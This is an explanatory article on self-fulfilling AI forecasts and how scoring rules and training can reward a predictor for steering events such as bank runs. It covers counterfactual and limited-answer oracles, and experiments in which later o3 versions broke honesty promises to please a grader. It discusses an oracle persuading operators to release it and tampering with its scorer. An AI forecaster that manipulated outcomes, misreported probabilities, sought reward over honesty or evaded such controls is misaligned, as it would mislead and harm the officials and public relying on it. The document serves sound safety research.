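The forecast of 100% has two faults, either of which can occur alone. It is not self-consistent, because it misreports the actual probability of a run, which is 94.6%. It also brings about a run, and the forecaster chooses it because a run is easier to predict. A forecast of 3% misreports the probability but does the bank no harm. A forecast of 90% is honest, but a forecaster that chose it over 60% to get a better score would be steering.

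Misreporting lowers the forecaster's expected penalty because small errors add very little to it. If the forecaster lowers an honest forecast of 10% to 9%, the actual risk falls to about 9.6%. The error adds only 0.00004 to the expected penalty, while the fall in uncertainty removes about 0.003, roughly 80 times as much. The forecaster benefits from lowering the forecast further until it reaches about 3%, where the error from another small reduction would add as much to the penalty as the fall in uncertainty would remove.

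The same thing happens at almost any self-consistent forecast. The slope of the penalty there is f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. This is zero only if readers ignore small changes in the forecast or the forecast is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a general version for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad enough range of smooth curves, the probability that a best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% is also self-consistent is zero.

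Scoring for accuracy can reward steering even when only one forecast is self-consistent. Suppose that the only forecast of a coup that would match the resulting risk is 80%, and that each ten-point change in the forecast moves the risk by two points in the same direction. The best-scoring forecast is 90%, which raises the risk to 82% and lowers the expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.154. The improvement is small, but a government that trusted the forecast would overestimate its risk by eight points.

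If the government's response lowers the risk, the forecaster misreports by exaggerating its warnings. Suppose the risk of a coup is 30% if the forecaster announces 0%, and each ten-point rise in the forecast leads officials to take precautions that cut the risk by 2.5 points. The honest forecast is 24%, because announcing it results in a 24% risk. A forecaster that announces about 28% gets a better score, because the extra precautions reduce the risk to about 23% and make the outcome more predictable. The exaggeration makes a coup slightly less likely, but the government pays for precautions based on a false number.

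Choosing among honest forecasts is a separate problem because the choice does not show up in the accuracy record. King and Mertens point out that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals".

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a self-consistent forecast between two others never has the best score of the three. On the bank-run curve, the honest forecast with the best score is therefore 10% or 90%, never 60%. Squared error scores 10% and 90% equally, but other proper rules favour one of them.

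### How large the misstatements can be

For squared error, the misstatement in the best-scoring forecast equals the slope of the reaction function at that forecast times the forecast's distance from 50%, unless the best-scoring forecast is 0% or 100%. In the coup example with an honest forecast of 80%, the slope is 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast is 40 points from 50%, so the misstatement is eight points. On the calm side of the bank-run curve, the slope near 3% is about 0.11 and the distance is 47 points, so the misstatement is about five points.

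Oesterheld and colleagues derived upper limits on the misstatement from this relationship. With squared error, the misstatement can be at most half of the reaction function's steepest slope. If a ten-point change in the forecast can move the risk by no more than one point, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by no more than five points. With the logarithmic score, the limit in this example is about two points. Both limits assume a smooth reaction function, so neither applies if a ministry guarantees deposits only when the forecast reaches 50%. If the guarantee cuts the risk from 70% to 10%, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 50%, which is 40 points above the actual risk.

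A forecaster can reach the limit for squared error for only a trivial gain in score. Suppose the honest forecast is 51% and every ten-point change in the forecast moves the event's probability by five points. Announcing 100% raises the actual probability to 75.5% and lowers the expected penalty only from 0.250 to 0.245. A forecaster that maximised its score would still announce 100%, overstating the probability by more than 24 points.

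As a forecast's influence grows, the forecaster misstates the risk less but steers it more. If the risk always equalled the forecast, so that f(p) = p, every forecast would be honest. The forecaster could then set the risk at any level, and would minimise its expected squared error by choosing either 0% or 100%. The gap between forecasts and outcomes is therefore a poor test of whether a highly influential forecaster is steering events.

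For events with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the best-scoring forecast in 948 cases. They measured the distance between forecast and reality by squaring the difference for each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. The average distance was 0.10, which is about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. A quarter of the forecasts had a distance above 0.138. Across their simulations, they conclude that errors above 5 to 10% are common.

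These simulations show what can happen, but the simulated audiences responded strongly to forecasts. In a typical case, a change in the forecast could move the outcome by more than half the size of that change. Few real forecasts have that much influence, though one that leads a government to close banks or call up reservists might.

### Scoring rules that reduce the problem

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a designer can choose a proper scoring rule that makes the misstatement as small as they like, provided the event has only two outcomes and the designer knows how steep the reaction function can be. Their rules reward accuracy on a scale that grows exponentially with the forecast, so even small misstatements noticeably lower the forecaster's expected score.

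The drawback is that the penalty for a small error varies greatly with the probability being forecast. If the steepest slope is 1, keeping the misstatement below five points requires a penalty about 28 times as large near 67% as near 50%. Keeping it below one point requires a ratio of about 17 million. A predictor trained on such a rule could become very accurate near 67% but remain inaccurate near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with the same guarantee has this kind of imbalance.

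These rules reduce misreporting but still favour one outcome. A rule whose stakes rise with the forecast would lead to a forecast near 90% on the bank-run curve, and therefore to a run. A rule whose stakes fall as the forecast rises would lead to a forecast near 10%. The designer has to know which outcome is better before choosing the rule.

No proper rule can make the misstatement arbitrarily small when a ministry wants probabilities for three or more outcomes, such as no bank run, a run on one bank and a run that spreads. With only two outcomes, a forecaster can misreport only up or down, and the rule can penalize that heavily. A third outcome lets the forecaster shift probability in a direction that hardly changes the reward for honest forecasts, while the public's reaction makes a higher-scoring outcome more likely. The misstatement guaranteed by the proof is small, so the theorem is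 less damaging than it sounds. When influence is weak, the guaranteed misstatement is only about 0.013 times the strength of that influence, although the true minimum may be larger.

A simpler way to favour the calm outcome is to add a fixed penalty whenever a run happens. This rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster without influence cannot avoid the extra penalty by lying. On the bank-run curve, a fixed penalty of 0.03 makes a forecast near 3% score better than one of 100%. But the penalty gives the forecaster an explicit incentive to prevent runs, and the designer has to decide how bad each possible event is. Hudson and Treutlein point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that asking a predictor to choose the forecast that is better for humanity brings back the problem of giving an AI system the right goals. Developers had hoped to avoid that problem by building a system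 that only answers questions.

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the reward for predictability instead. The designer gives the same forecast p in n similar cases, records the share r in which the event happens, and charges the penalty

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term removes the part of the penalty that is due to chance, so the expected penalty is (p − f(p))², the squared difference between the forecast and the probability of a run once that forecast is announced. This is zero for the honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, and 0.003 for announcing that a run is certain. The forecaster therefore has no reason to misreport or to prefer one honest forecast to another, but the rule does nothing to help depositors avoid the 90% forecast.

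This method needs at least two outcomes that follow from the same forecast independently of each other. Bank crises are rarely independent, because a run on one bank frightens depositors at others.

Competition might also remove the reward for predictability. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors, in which one gains only what others lose, so none benefits when an event becomes easier for all of them to forecast. But in a simple version with a single public event, a forecaster can still gain by steering the event away from a rival's forecast. Suppose two forecasters both announce a 90% chance of a bank run, and depositors react to the average. If one switches to 0%, the average falls to 45% and the risk of a run falls to about 41%. That is closer to 0% than to 90%, so the forecaster who switched scores better than the rival.

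### Fixed pay with audits

An employer can pay a human expert a salary and punish dishonesty instead of paying for accuracy. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models this idea with an audit that is more likely to expose larger misreports. The forecaster's expected penalty therefore grows with the gap between the forecast and the event's probability before any influence.

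Chan proved that adding an audit to a strictly proper rule never makes honesty the best choice, however large the fine, unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. In one version of the model, the event's probability drifts towards the forecast. If b is the original probability, α is the strength of the drift and the audit costs c times the squared misstatement, the best forecast under squared error is

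b + α(2b − 1)/(2c + 2 − 4α),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and c is above 2α − 1. The earlier coup example has b = 0.8 and α = 0.2, so the forecaster announces 90% without an audit. An audit with c = 1 reduces this to about 84%, and one with c = 10 to about 81%. The misstatement shrinks but never disappears, because the accuracy score still rewards a small one.

Chan proposes removing that reward. If the forecaster is paid the same whatever happens, it can gain only by lowering its risk of failing the audit, and honest reporting minimises that risk. But the auditor needs a way to tell how far the forecast is from the true probability, and someone who already knew that probability would not need the forecaster. Chan acknowledges this, and adds that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The payment rule must also give forecasters a reason to find out the probability,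 which a fixed salary does not.

The audit rule also depends on what counts as honest. In another version of Chan's model, extreme forecasts pull the event's probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If the original probability is 90%, announcing 90% reduces it to about 64%. The only forecast that would still be accurate after being announced is about 78%. A government that wants to know what will happen after it reads the forecast needs that figure, but the audit would treat it as dishonest and penalise the forecaster.

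### How bad a self-confirming forecast can be

A self-consistent forecast can be far from what would have happened without it. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million but asks it to predict the amount before handing over the money. If the donor then gives £1 less than the prediction, the only correct prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a maximum of £2 million, the only correct prediction is £2 million. The amount on the original cheque doesn't affect either result.

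The example works only if the donor's gift rises by almost a pound for each extra pound in the prediction. If it rose by only 90 pence, a charity that predicted £1 million would receive £999,999, and the correct prediction would be £999,990. Any fixed rise of less than a pound per pound predicted limits how far the correct prediction can move. Armstrong agrees that real donors are rarely so sensitive, and that self-fulfilling forecasts mostly affect events that were already finely balanced.

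Armstrong's more plausible worry is that a forecast can suggest a course of action the reader had not considered. The owner of a company with a yearly profit of £100,000 asks an AI system to forecast next year's profit. If the forecast is zero, the owner assumes the system has detected a fatal problem and closes the company, so the forecast comes true. If it is £10 million, the owner looks for a project that could earn that much and invests everything in it. Similarly, a government told that a peace proposal has no chance might abandon it, and nobody would learn whether it could have succeeded.

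Hudson and Treutlein argue that self-consistent forecasts will tend to look good to the people who receive them, because people usually don't take an action if they see that it will turn out badly. A cabinet that controls the outcome can therefore refuse to fulfil a forecast of disaster. This safeguard fails when each person gains by acting on the bad news, as investors do when they sell before an expected fall in prices. The same applies to depositors and frightened military rivals.

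In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about these dangers. A company builds a machine to make accurate predictions, and people begin to worry about how it will affect the world. Whether the machine predicts that stocks will rise or fall, investors will make the prediction come true by buying or selling. The machine's only goal is accuracy, but either prediction would be accurate, so that goal does not determine which one it should make.

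The story also raises the possibility that competition for accuracy could reward surprises. If predictors gain by outperforming each other, an event that everyone expects gives none of them much advantage. Suppose one predictor gives a coup a 90% chance and its rivals give it 10%. If the coup happens, its squared-error penalty is 0.01 and theirs is 0.81. The first predictor would therefore gain from causing the coup, even though a coup makes the country less predictable for everyone else. Which events a predictor would steer toward depends on how the score is calculated, and a preference for predictable events is only the simplest case.

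### What steering requires

A predictor needs some model of its own influence to steer events deliberately, but the model can be crude. A predictor that knew only how depositors respond to small changes in its forecast could move from 10% to 3% on the bank-run curve, because each step improves its score. It would not reach 100% by small steps, because the expected penalty rises to about 0.25 in between. To choose 100% and cause the run, it would have to predict how depositors would react to a forecast very different from its current one.

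The predictor also needs enough influence to make steering worthwhile. In the coup example with an honest forecast of 80%, misreporting reduces the expected penalty by 0.006. If the influence were a tenth as strong, the reduction would be about 160 times smaller. For most questions about company results or the weather, a predictor would gain almost nothing by steering and would do better to look for more evidence. For a government's main adviser on bank failures, the gain could be large enough to matter.

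Finally, the predictor needs an incentive to use its influence. Hudson and Treutlein compare a predictor that maximises its expected score with one that reports the probabilities it believes. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance of event A would make that probability correct, and so would announcing 30%. The expected squared-error penalties are 0.16 and 0.21, so the score-maximiser announces 80%. The truthful predictor has no preference and might announce whichever it finds first. The two predictors give identical answers to questions where forecasts have no influence, so a benchmark made up only of such questions cannot distinguish them.

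A predictor's incentives also depend on how its objective counts later scores. If the objective covers only the current question, the predictor can gain only by influencing that question's outcome. If it minimises the total penalty over all the questions it will answer, it could gain by discouraging difficult questions, or all questions. If it maximises a total reward for correct answers, it would gain from being asked many easy questions quickly. A predictor whose objective includes earlier forecasts could also use today's warning to make last week's come true. A ministry that asks for a new forecast every morning gives such a predictor many opportunities to do this, and a check that scores each forecast separately could miss the pattern.

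## Whether current training methods produce predictors that steer

A predictor may never learn to steer, even if its scoring rule rewards steering. It can learn to steer only if the effects of its forecasts influence its training scores, and in most of the methods that developers described in 2025 and 2026, those effects do not influence the scores. Nobody has shown an AI forecaster steering a government.

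| Training method | Can a forecast improve its score by changing the outcome? | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting past text | No | Honest probabilities |
| Reinforcement learning on resolved questions | No | Honest probabilities |
| Live questions, treating each outcome as given | Yes, but training ignores it | A self-consistent forecast |
| Live questions, comparing forecasts that led to different outcomes | Yes | The best score, by steering if necessary |
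| Keeping the forecaster with the best record | Yes, if rival forecasts led to different outcomes | The best score, by steering if necessary |

### Past text and resolved questions

Language models first learn by predicting text that already exists. A model that predicts the next word of an old newspaper cannot change what the newspaper printed, so it scores best by giving its actual estimate of each word's probability. It may learn from such text that rumours can start bank runs, but starting one would not improve its score.

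Developers often then use reinforcement learning, usually on questions with known answers. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more common. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with the squared-error score as the reward. The model searched the web for evidence, but filters hid everything published after each question's cutoff date. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost.

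Other projects differ mainly in where they get their questions and how they use the answers. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) had a model produce several forecasts for each resolved question, then trained it to prefer those closer to the outcome. If the event had not happened, for example, a forecast of 5% ranked above one of 10%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) drew its questions from monthly news archives. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model for comparison on 52,183 questions with answers dated between August 2025 and February 2026.

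*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) comes closer to a ministry's daily briefing because it replays past events date by date, and the model revises its forecast as new evidence appears. But the model's forecasts don't change the evidence it sees later, so it cannot make last week's warning come true by issuing another today.

A slower feedback loop remains, because a forecast published this year may change events that appear in next year's training data. Developers will then train the next model on those events as if the forecast had not influenced them. Like the retraining described earlier, this tends to produce self-consistent forecasts rather than the best-scoring ones.

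### Live questions

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained forecasters on events that had not yet happened. The system collects about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. At 20:00 the forecaster searches the web and gives its probabilities. At 20:30 the next day the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

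These forecasts come before the outcomes, so they could in principle affect them, but the system stores the forecasts until the answers arrive, and a typical question is whether the day's highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. An earlier live system from UniPat AI scored the forecaster's research against a rubric instead of using the outcome. According to Han and colleagues, this leaves a gap between the reward and the aim of predicting well, but it keeps a forecast's effect on events out of the reward.

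None of the systems above keeps learning from crises in which officials had read its forecasts. If a ministry's forecaster did, its training might reward steering, depending on how the training used the outcomes.

### Treating the outcome as given

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analysed the simplest case. A forecaster announces p, observes the outcome x (1 for a run, 0 for none), and takes a small step that would have reduced its penalty, (p − x)². The size and direction of the step come from the slope of the penalty, 2(p − x), with x treated as a fixed fact. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, because the calculation stops before it reaches the forecast's effect on x. Since a run happens with probability f(p), the average slope is

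2(p − f(p)).

This is zero only when p = f(p), so the forecaster stops drifting only at a self-consistent forecast. If the calculation included the forecast's influence, the slope would be

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

At a forecast of 10% on the bank-run curve, the first term is zero and the second is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A forecaster that accounted for its influence on the outcome would therefore lower its forecast towards 3%, while one that ignored that influence would stay near 10%.

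Suppose the forecaster announces a 30% risk of a run, and the announcement makes the actual risk 24.6%. Each update moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the outcome, so it rises to 37% if there is a run and falls to 27% if there isn't. On average the forecast falls by about half a percentage point, and over many crises it drifts towards 10%.

Treutlein and Hudson proved that sufficiently small training steps converge to a self-consistent forecast from nearby starting points if the slope of the reaction function at that forecast is below 1. On the bank-run curve, the forecasts of 10% and 90% meet this condition, but 60% does not. Small steps can also converge when full retraining doesn't. For example, if a ministry's precautions cut the risk by two points for every extra point in the forecast, full retraining overshoots by more each time, while small steps converge.

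The result does not show which self-consistent forecast the training will reach, which depends, as with full retraining, on the starting point and on luck. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than letting a predictor choose the forecast that scores best, because a forecast reached this way isn't chosen to serve the predictor's goals. But a forecast of 90% harms depositors as much when training reaches it by accident as when the predictor chooses it. Treutlein and Hudson add that a predictor might influence events to find a self-consistent forecast, so they think the safest predictors would forecast only what they cannot affect.

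### Comparing forecasts by their scores

Some training methods try different forecasts and favour those that scored better. If each forecast is scored against the outcome it led to, the scores reflect its influence on that outcome. Q-learning, for example, estimates the average score of every forecast it could make and chooses the one with the highest average. On the bank-run curve, Treutlein and Hudson's analysis implies that it would eventually choose 100% and cause a run, if it had tried forecasts near 100% often enough to learn their scores.

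Afifi and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. If a developer applies it to live questions, all the attempts are scored against the same outcome. Suppose a forecaster makes two attempts, 3% and 10%, and depositors see only the 3%. The risk of a run becomes 8.2%. The unread 10% has the lower expected penalty, 0.076 against 0.078, because it is closer to the actual risk. The 3% forecast made the outcome more predictable, but both attempts benefited equally from that, so training favours the self-consistent 10%.

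If the forecaster instead announced 3% at some banks and 10% at others, the expected penalty would be 0.078 for the 3% forecasts and 0.090 for the 10% forecasts, so training would favour 3%. Whether the same algorithm rewards steering could therefore depend on how developers group the forecasts they compare.

Scoring several forecasts against the same outcome does not remove every reward for steering. Suppose a forecaster makes two attempts at predicting the risk of a bank run, one of 100% and one of 10%, and depositors see only the 100% forecast. The risk then rises to about 95%, and if the run happens, the 100% forecast scores far better than the 10% one. A forecaster that normally says 10% would rarely try 100%, but a single success could greatly affect what it learns.

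### Keeping the forecaster with the best record

Customers and developers also shape forecasters by choosing which ones to keep. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when such selection leads learners to change their own data. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and they tested in experiments whether changing the training method could reveal such an incentive.

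In the first test, a learner predicted two random numbers that were both zero on average, so the best guess for each was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for the second number made the first number exactly zero in the next round, and therefore easier to predict. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected penalty in the current round. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never guessed above 0.5 for the second number.

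Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed accuracy in one round to make the next one easier. Frequent replacement also made this more common. The scoring rule and the way each learner updated itself between replacements had not changed.

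The second test was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, or betraying the other. Here, each learner played against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. The learners were supposed to count only the current round, so they should have defected. Selection again produced learners that cooperated, giving up points now to gain more later, even when selection happened after every round. A learner that cooperated in one round had probably cooperated in the round before, so it tended to have a better score at selection. Q-learning made a similar mistake without any selection, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

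A ministry could also overrate a forecaster whose earlier warnings had made a country more predictable, because the forecaster would look skilful even if its latest forecasts were ordinary.

The third experiment simulated a news site whose recommendations changed what readers liked and which readers stayed. Selection produced more accurate recommenders sooner, but also faster and larger changes in readers' interests. At the same level of accuracy, selection led to larger changes than ordinary training only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and to smaller changes in less accurate ones. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in the first two experiments, with some exceptions, but did not work well in the third.

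These experiments trained very small learners in environments designed to include a hidden incentive, so they show that selection can reveal such an incentive, but not how often it does. *Joint Scoring Rules* reports a later toy experiment in which training models to compete in a zero-sum game could remove their learned manipulation of outcomes. Published versions of either experiment that use language-model forecasters are hard to find.

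On the bank-run curve, selection could favour a disastrous forecaster fairly quickly. Suppose a government tries two suppliers, each on 20 similar banks in a separate region. One always announces a 10% chance of a run, and the other always announces 100%. On average, two of the first supplier's banks suffer runs, compared with about 19 of the second's. Yet the second supplier has about a 63% chance of getting the better squared-error score, and a 10% chance of a tie. Officials would notice the failed banks, but they might credit the supplier with foreseeing the failures.

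Public rankings carry less of this risk because entrants usually answer the same questions and are judged against the same outcomes. The risk is greater when rival suppliers advertise their records with different governments.

### Forecasters who interfered with events

Human forecasters have sometimes interfered with the results that determined their rewards. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* collects cases, some of them speculative. Replication Markets, a project that asked people to predict which scientific findings would hold up, paid some prizes before anyone had repeated the studies, using an estimate calculated from the participants' own answers. In one round the organisers discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the surveys. They said it would have changed some forecasts and prizes, though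 less than they had feared.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has hosted questions whose answers depend partly on its users' predictions. A commenter on a collection of these questions reports at least one case of manipulation. Interfering was easy because the forecasts directly affected the results.

Changing an outside event is harder, and the evidence is less clear. In 2017 an unknown polling firm, Delphi Analytica, published a poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. Screenshots linked the firm to users of the betting site PredictIt. A contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. Anyone who knew the poll was fake could have profited from the fall without affecting the election. The firm denied it had tried to move the market, and one political scientist thought trolling was the main motive. But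 Kid Rock shared the poll and later said he would take a "hard look" at running.

Some investors openly make their own forecasts come true. The hedge fund Third Point has bought shares in troubled companies and then replaced their managers to restore profits. Such a fund has money and voting rights, but a predictor can influence events only through its forecasts.

The case that most resembles advice to governments shows no sign of steering. A widely noticed 2014 forecast projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. It was later credited with helping to trigger the international response that prevented this. The forecast probably changed what governments did, but that change would have lowered its accuracy score.

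### Models that pursue reward

A model trained only on resolved questions may still steer when it forecasts an unresolved one. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists this among the ways steering could arise without any training on a forecast's effects. Truthful predictors and score-maximisers give the same answers to past questions, so developers cannot tell from the training data which kind they have produced.

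Some recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can produce models that pursue a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

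Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences on programming style more often than those of users or developers. The effect may not be general, however. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

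*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about the reward helps with every task while a specialised habit helps with only a few. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In the experiments in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait could spread merely because it was correlated with reward, but only if it appeared in the model's outputs.

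A forecaster's earlier training matters to a government that uses it. Developers usually build forecasters from general models that have already had reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks. A model could learn to pursue reward on those tasks and continue to pursue it when forecasting, even if every forecasting question it trained on had already resolved.

A reward-seeking model would steer only if it also believed that someone would score its forecast against the eventual outcome, and recognised that the forecast could change that outcome. Højmark and colleagues tested neither belief. A model that thought its grader preferred cautious answers might give cautious answers, which would make its forecasts less accurate, but it would not be trying to influence events.

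Researchers could adapt that method to forecasting. Two copies of a forecaster would learn that depositors will read its forecasts and react as the bank-run curve describes. One copy would also learn that its grader uses squared error, while the other would learn that its grader checks only whether the forecast matches the resulting risk. A truthful forecaster would have no reason to treat the two cases differently and could answer 10% in both. A reward-seeker that understood its influence would move to 3% or 100% under squared error. Existing forecasting benchmarks do not make this comparison, and published tests of whether language-model forecasters account for or exploit their own influence are hard to find.

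## Predictors scored only on forecasts nobody read

A predictor can gain by steering events only if its score depends on events that its forecast has changed. Developers could prevent this by scoring only the forecasts that nobody has read. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a way to do this and still get useful answers from an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They called the design a counterfactual oracle.

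### How random withholding works

Suppose a finance ministry asks for the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run within the month.

1. The predictor gives a probability, and a computer stores it where nobody can see it.
2. A random number generator decides whether to withhold the forecast. In this example it does so on one occasion in 20.
3. If the generator withholds the forecast, nobody ever reads it. At the end of the month a program checks whether the bank had a run and scores the forecast.
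4. On the other 19 occasions the predictor gets a score of zero, whatever happens to the bank, and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast.

The predictor can't improve its score by influencing events, because nobody reads the forecasts that are scored, and the forecasts people do read don't count towards its score. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) reaches this conclusion by drawing one diagram of cause and effect for forecasts that are read and another for those that aren't, then checking which arrows remain in each.

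The same result follows from the squared-error score. If w is the chance of withholding and u is the probability of a run when nobody reads the forecast, the expected penalty for a forecast of p is

w[(p − u)² + u(1 − u)].

The reaction function f does not appear, because nobody reacts to a forecast that is scored. The best forecast is therefore the true probability, u, as it is for any forecaster without influence. This holds however rarely forecasts are withheld, and w affects only how often the predictor gets feedback.

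### The bank-run curve with and without readers

The bank-run curve gives only the risk of a run after an announcement. Suppose the risk without an announcement is 30%.

| Forecast | Expected penalty if people read it | Expected penalty if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.078 | 0.283 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| 30% | 0.188 | 0.210 |
| 100% | 0.054 | 0.700 |

Random withholding reverses the order: the forecast of 100%, which scores best when people read it, now scores worst, and 30% scores best.

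Once depositors read the forecast of 30%, the risk falls to 24.6%. The forecast would have been right if nobody had read it, but it is now about five points too high. On this curve the gap is never more than about eight points, but a government's response can make it much larger. Suppose the risk is 70% if nobody reads the forecast, and the government responds to the forecast with a guarantee that cuts the risk to 10%. The forecast of 70% is then 60 points too high.

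Armstrong and O'Rourke found such a gap in a small experiment with 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A simple neural network trained only on withheld forecasts learned to predict the unread profits almost perfectly, but its forecasts were still wrong when people read them. For a company that would have earned 6 if nobody had read the forecast, it forecast 6, and the company earned 7.8 once people read it. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after people read it.

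Withholding also removes only the influence of the current forecast. Suppose the ministry publishes a forecast every week, and the risk if nobody reads that week's forecast is whatever risk the previous forecast produced. A first forecast of 65% then leads to higher and higher forecasts, up to about 90%, just as under ordinary retraining. The rising forecasts don't improve the predictor's score, but the depositors still panic.

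### Training on randomly chosen occasions

A version for sequence prediction needs no reward. The predictor receives a running record of observations and past forecasts. Whenever the system withholds a forecast, it adds a marker to the record, and the predictor always forecasts the next observation as though the marker had just appeared. The difference between this forecast and one made without the marker is a rough measure of how much releasing a forecast affects the outcome. In the bank example, the predictor would forecast 30% with the marker and perhaps a self-consistent 10% without it.

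Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the design in ordinary machine-learning terms. Each withheld forecast becomes a training example, with the actual outcome as the correct answer, and the predictor keeps learning this way after its release. The random choice of which forecasts to withhold comes after the forecast is made, so the predictor cannot tell which ones will be used for training. Wei Dai quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that the training cases therefore cannot differ noticeably from the rest. A predictor that behaves well in training should behave equally well when people read its forecasts.

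The live training system FutureWorld already comes close to this, but random withholding takes the training questions from the ministry's own list.

The argument assumes that the predictor optimizes only its score on the current question. A predictor that also optimized later scores could use published forecasts to make later questions easier. If it forecast a bank run with certainty and the resulting panic lasted until the next withheld forecast, the lowest possible expected penalty on that withheld forecast would fall from 0.21 to 0.05. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, several researchers concluded that ordinary gradient descent does not reward this behaviour, because it improves the predictor's performance on one question at a time. Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that methods which copy the most successful predictors do reward it. One participant also thought that training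 might produce such a predictor without rewarding the behaviour, if optimizing across questions is simpler to learn.

Wei Dai at first thought the scoring program was secure, since it only measures the distance between two numbers. A commenter replied that the program runs on a physical machine, which a very capable system might tamper with, and Wei Dai partly accepted the point. In a ministry, people are more likely than the AI to interfere with the scheme. A minister may insist on seeing a withheld forecast during a crisis. If officials do this regularly and the program still scores those forecasts, the AI is again rewarded for using its forecasts to steer events in the most dangerous cases.

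### Limiting the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle or limited-answer oracle, protects against persuasion. They assume, as a worst case, that the AI system could write at least one message that would convince its operators to release it from their control. TheQ&A is therefore restricted to a short list of answers that the operators have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no", and the system can only choose from that list.

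A forecaster that reports only a whole-number percentage has just 101 possible answers, which leaves little room for persuasion. But most AI forecasters also explain their reasoning in prose, and a ministry that reads the explanation loses this protection.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because people read the answer before the oracle is scored. Suppose the only permitted answers are "run" and "no run", and depositors treat them as forecasts of 100% and 0%. If the oracle gave no answer, "no run" would be correct 70% of the time. Once depositors hear an answer, "no run" is correct 92% of the time and "run" 95%. The oracle would therefore answer "run" and cause one. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives one.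 The bank question fails this test because its best answer changes from "no run" to "run".

Several short answers can also add up to a dangerous message. Operators who consider any five-bit message safe might ask two oracles for five bits each, which together allow 1,024 possible answers. Each oracle could supply half of a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and scoring each answer before asking for the next, which is possible only if each part of the question has its own verifiable answer.

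### A forecast about the wrong world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle "describes the wrong world". The oracle's answer assumes that nobody will read it, and anyone reading it knows that this is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in. Heitzig would rather ask about the world after the answer is known, and have the oracle report a set of probabilities.

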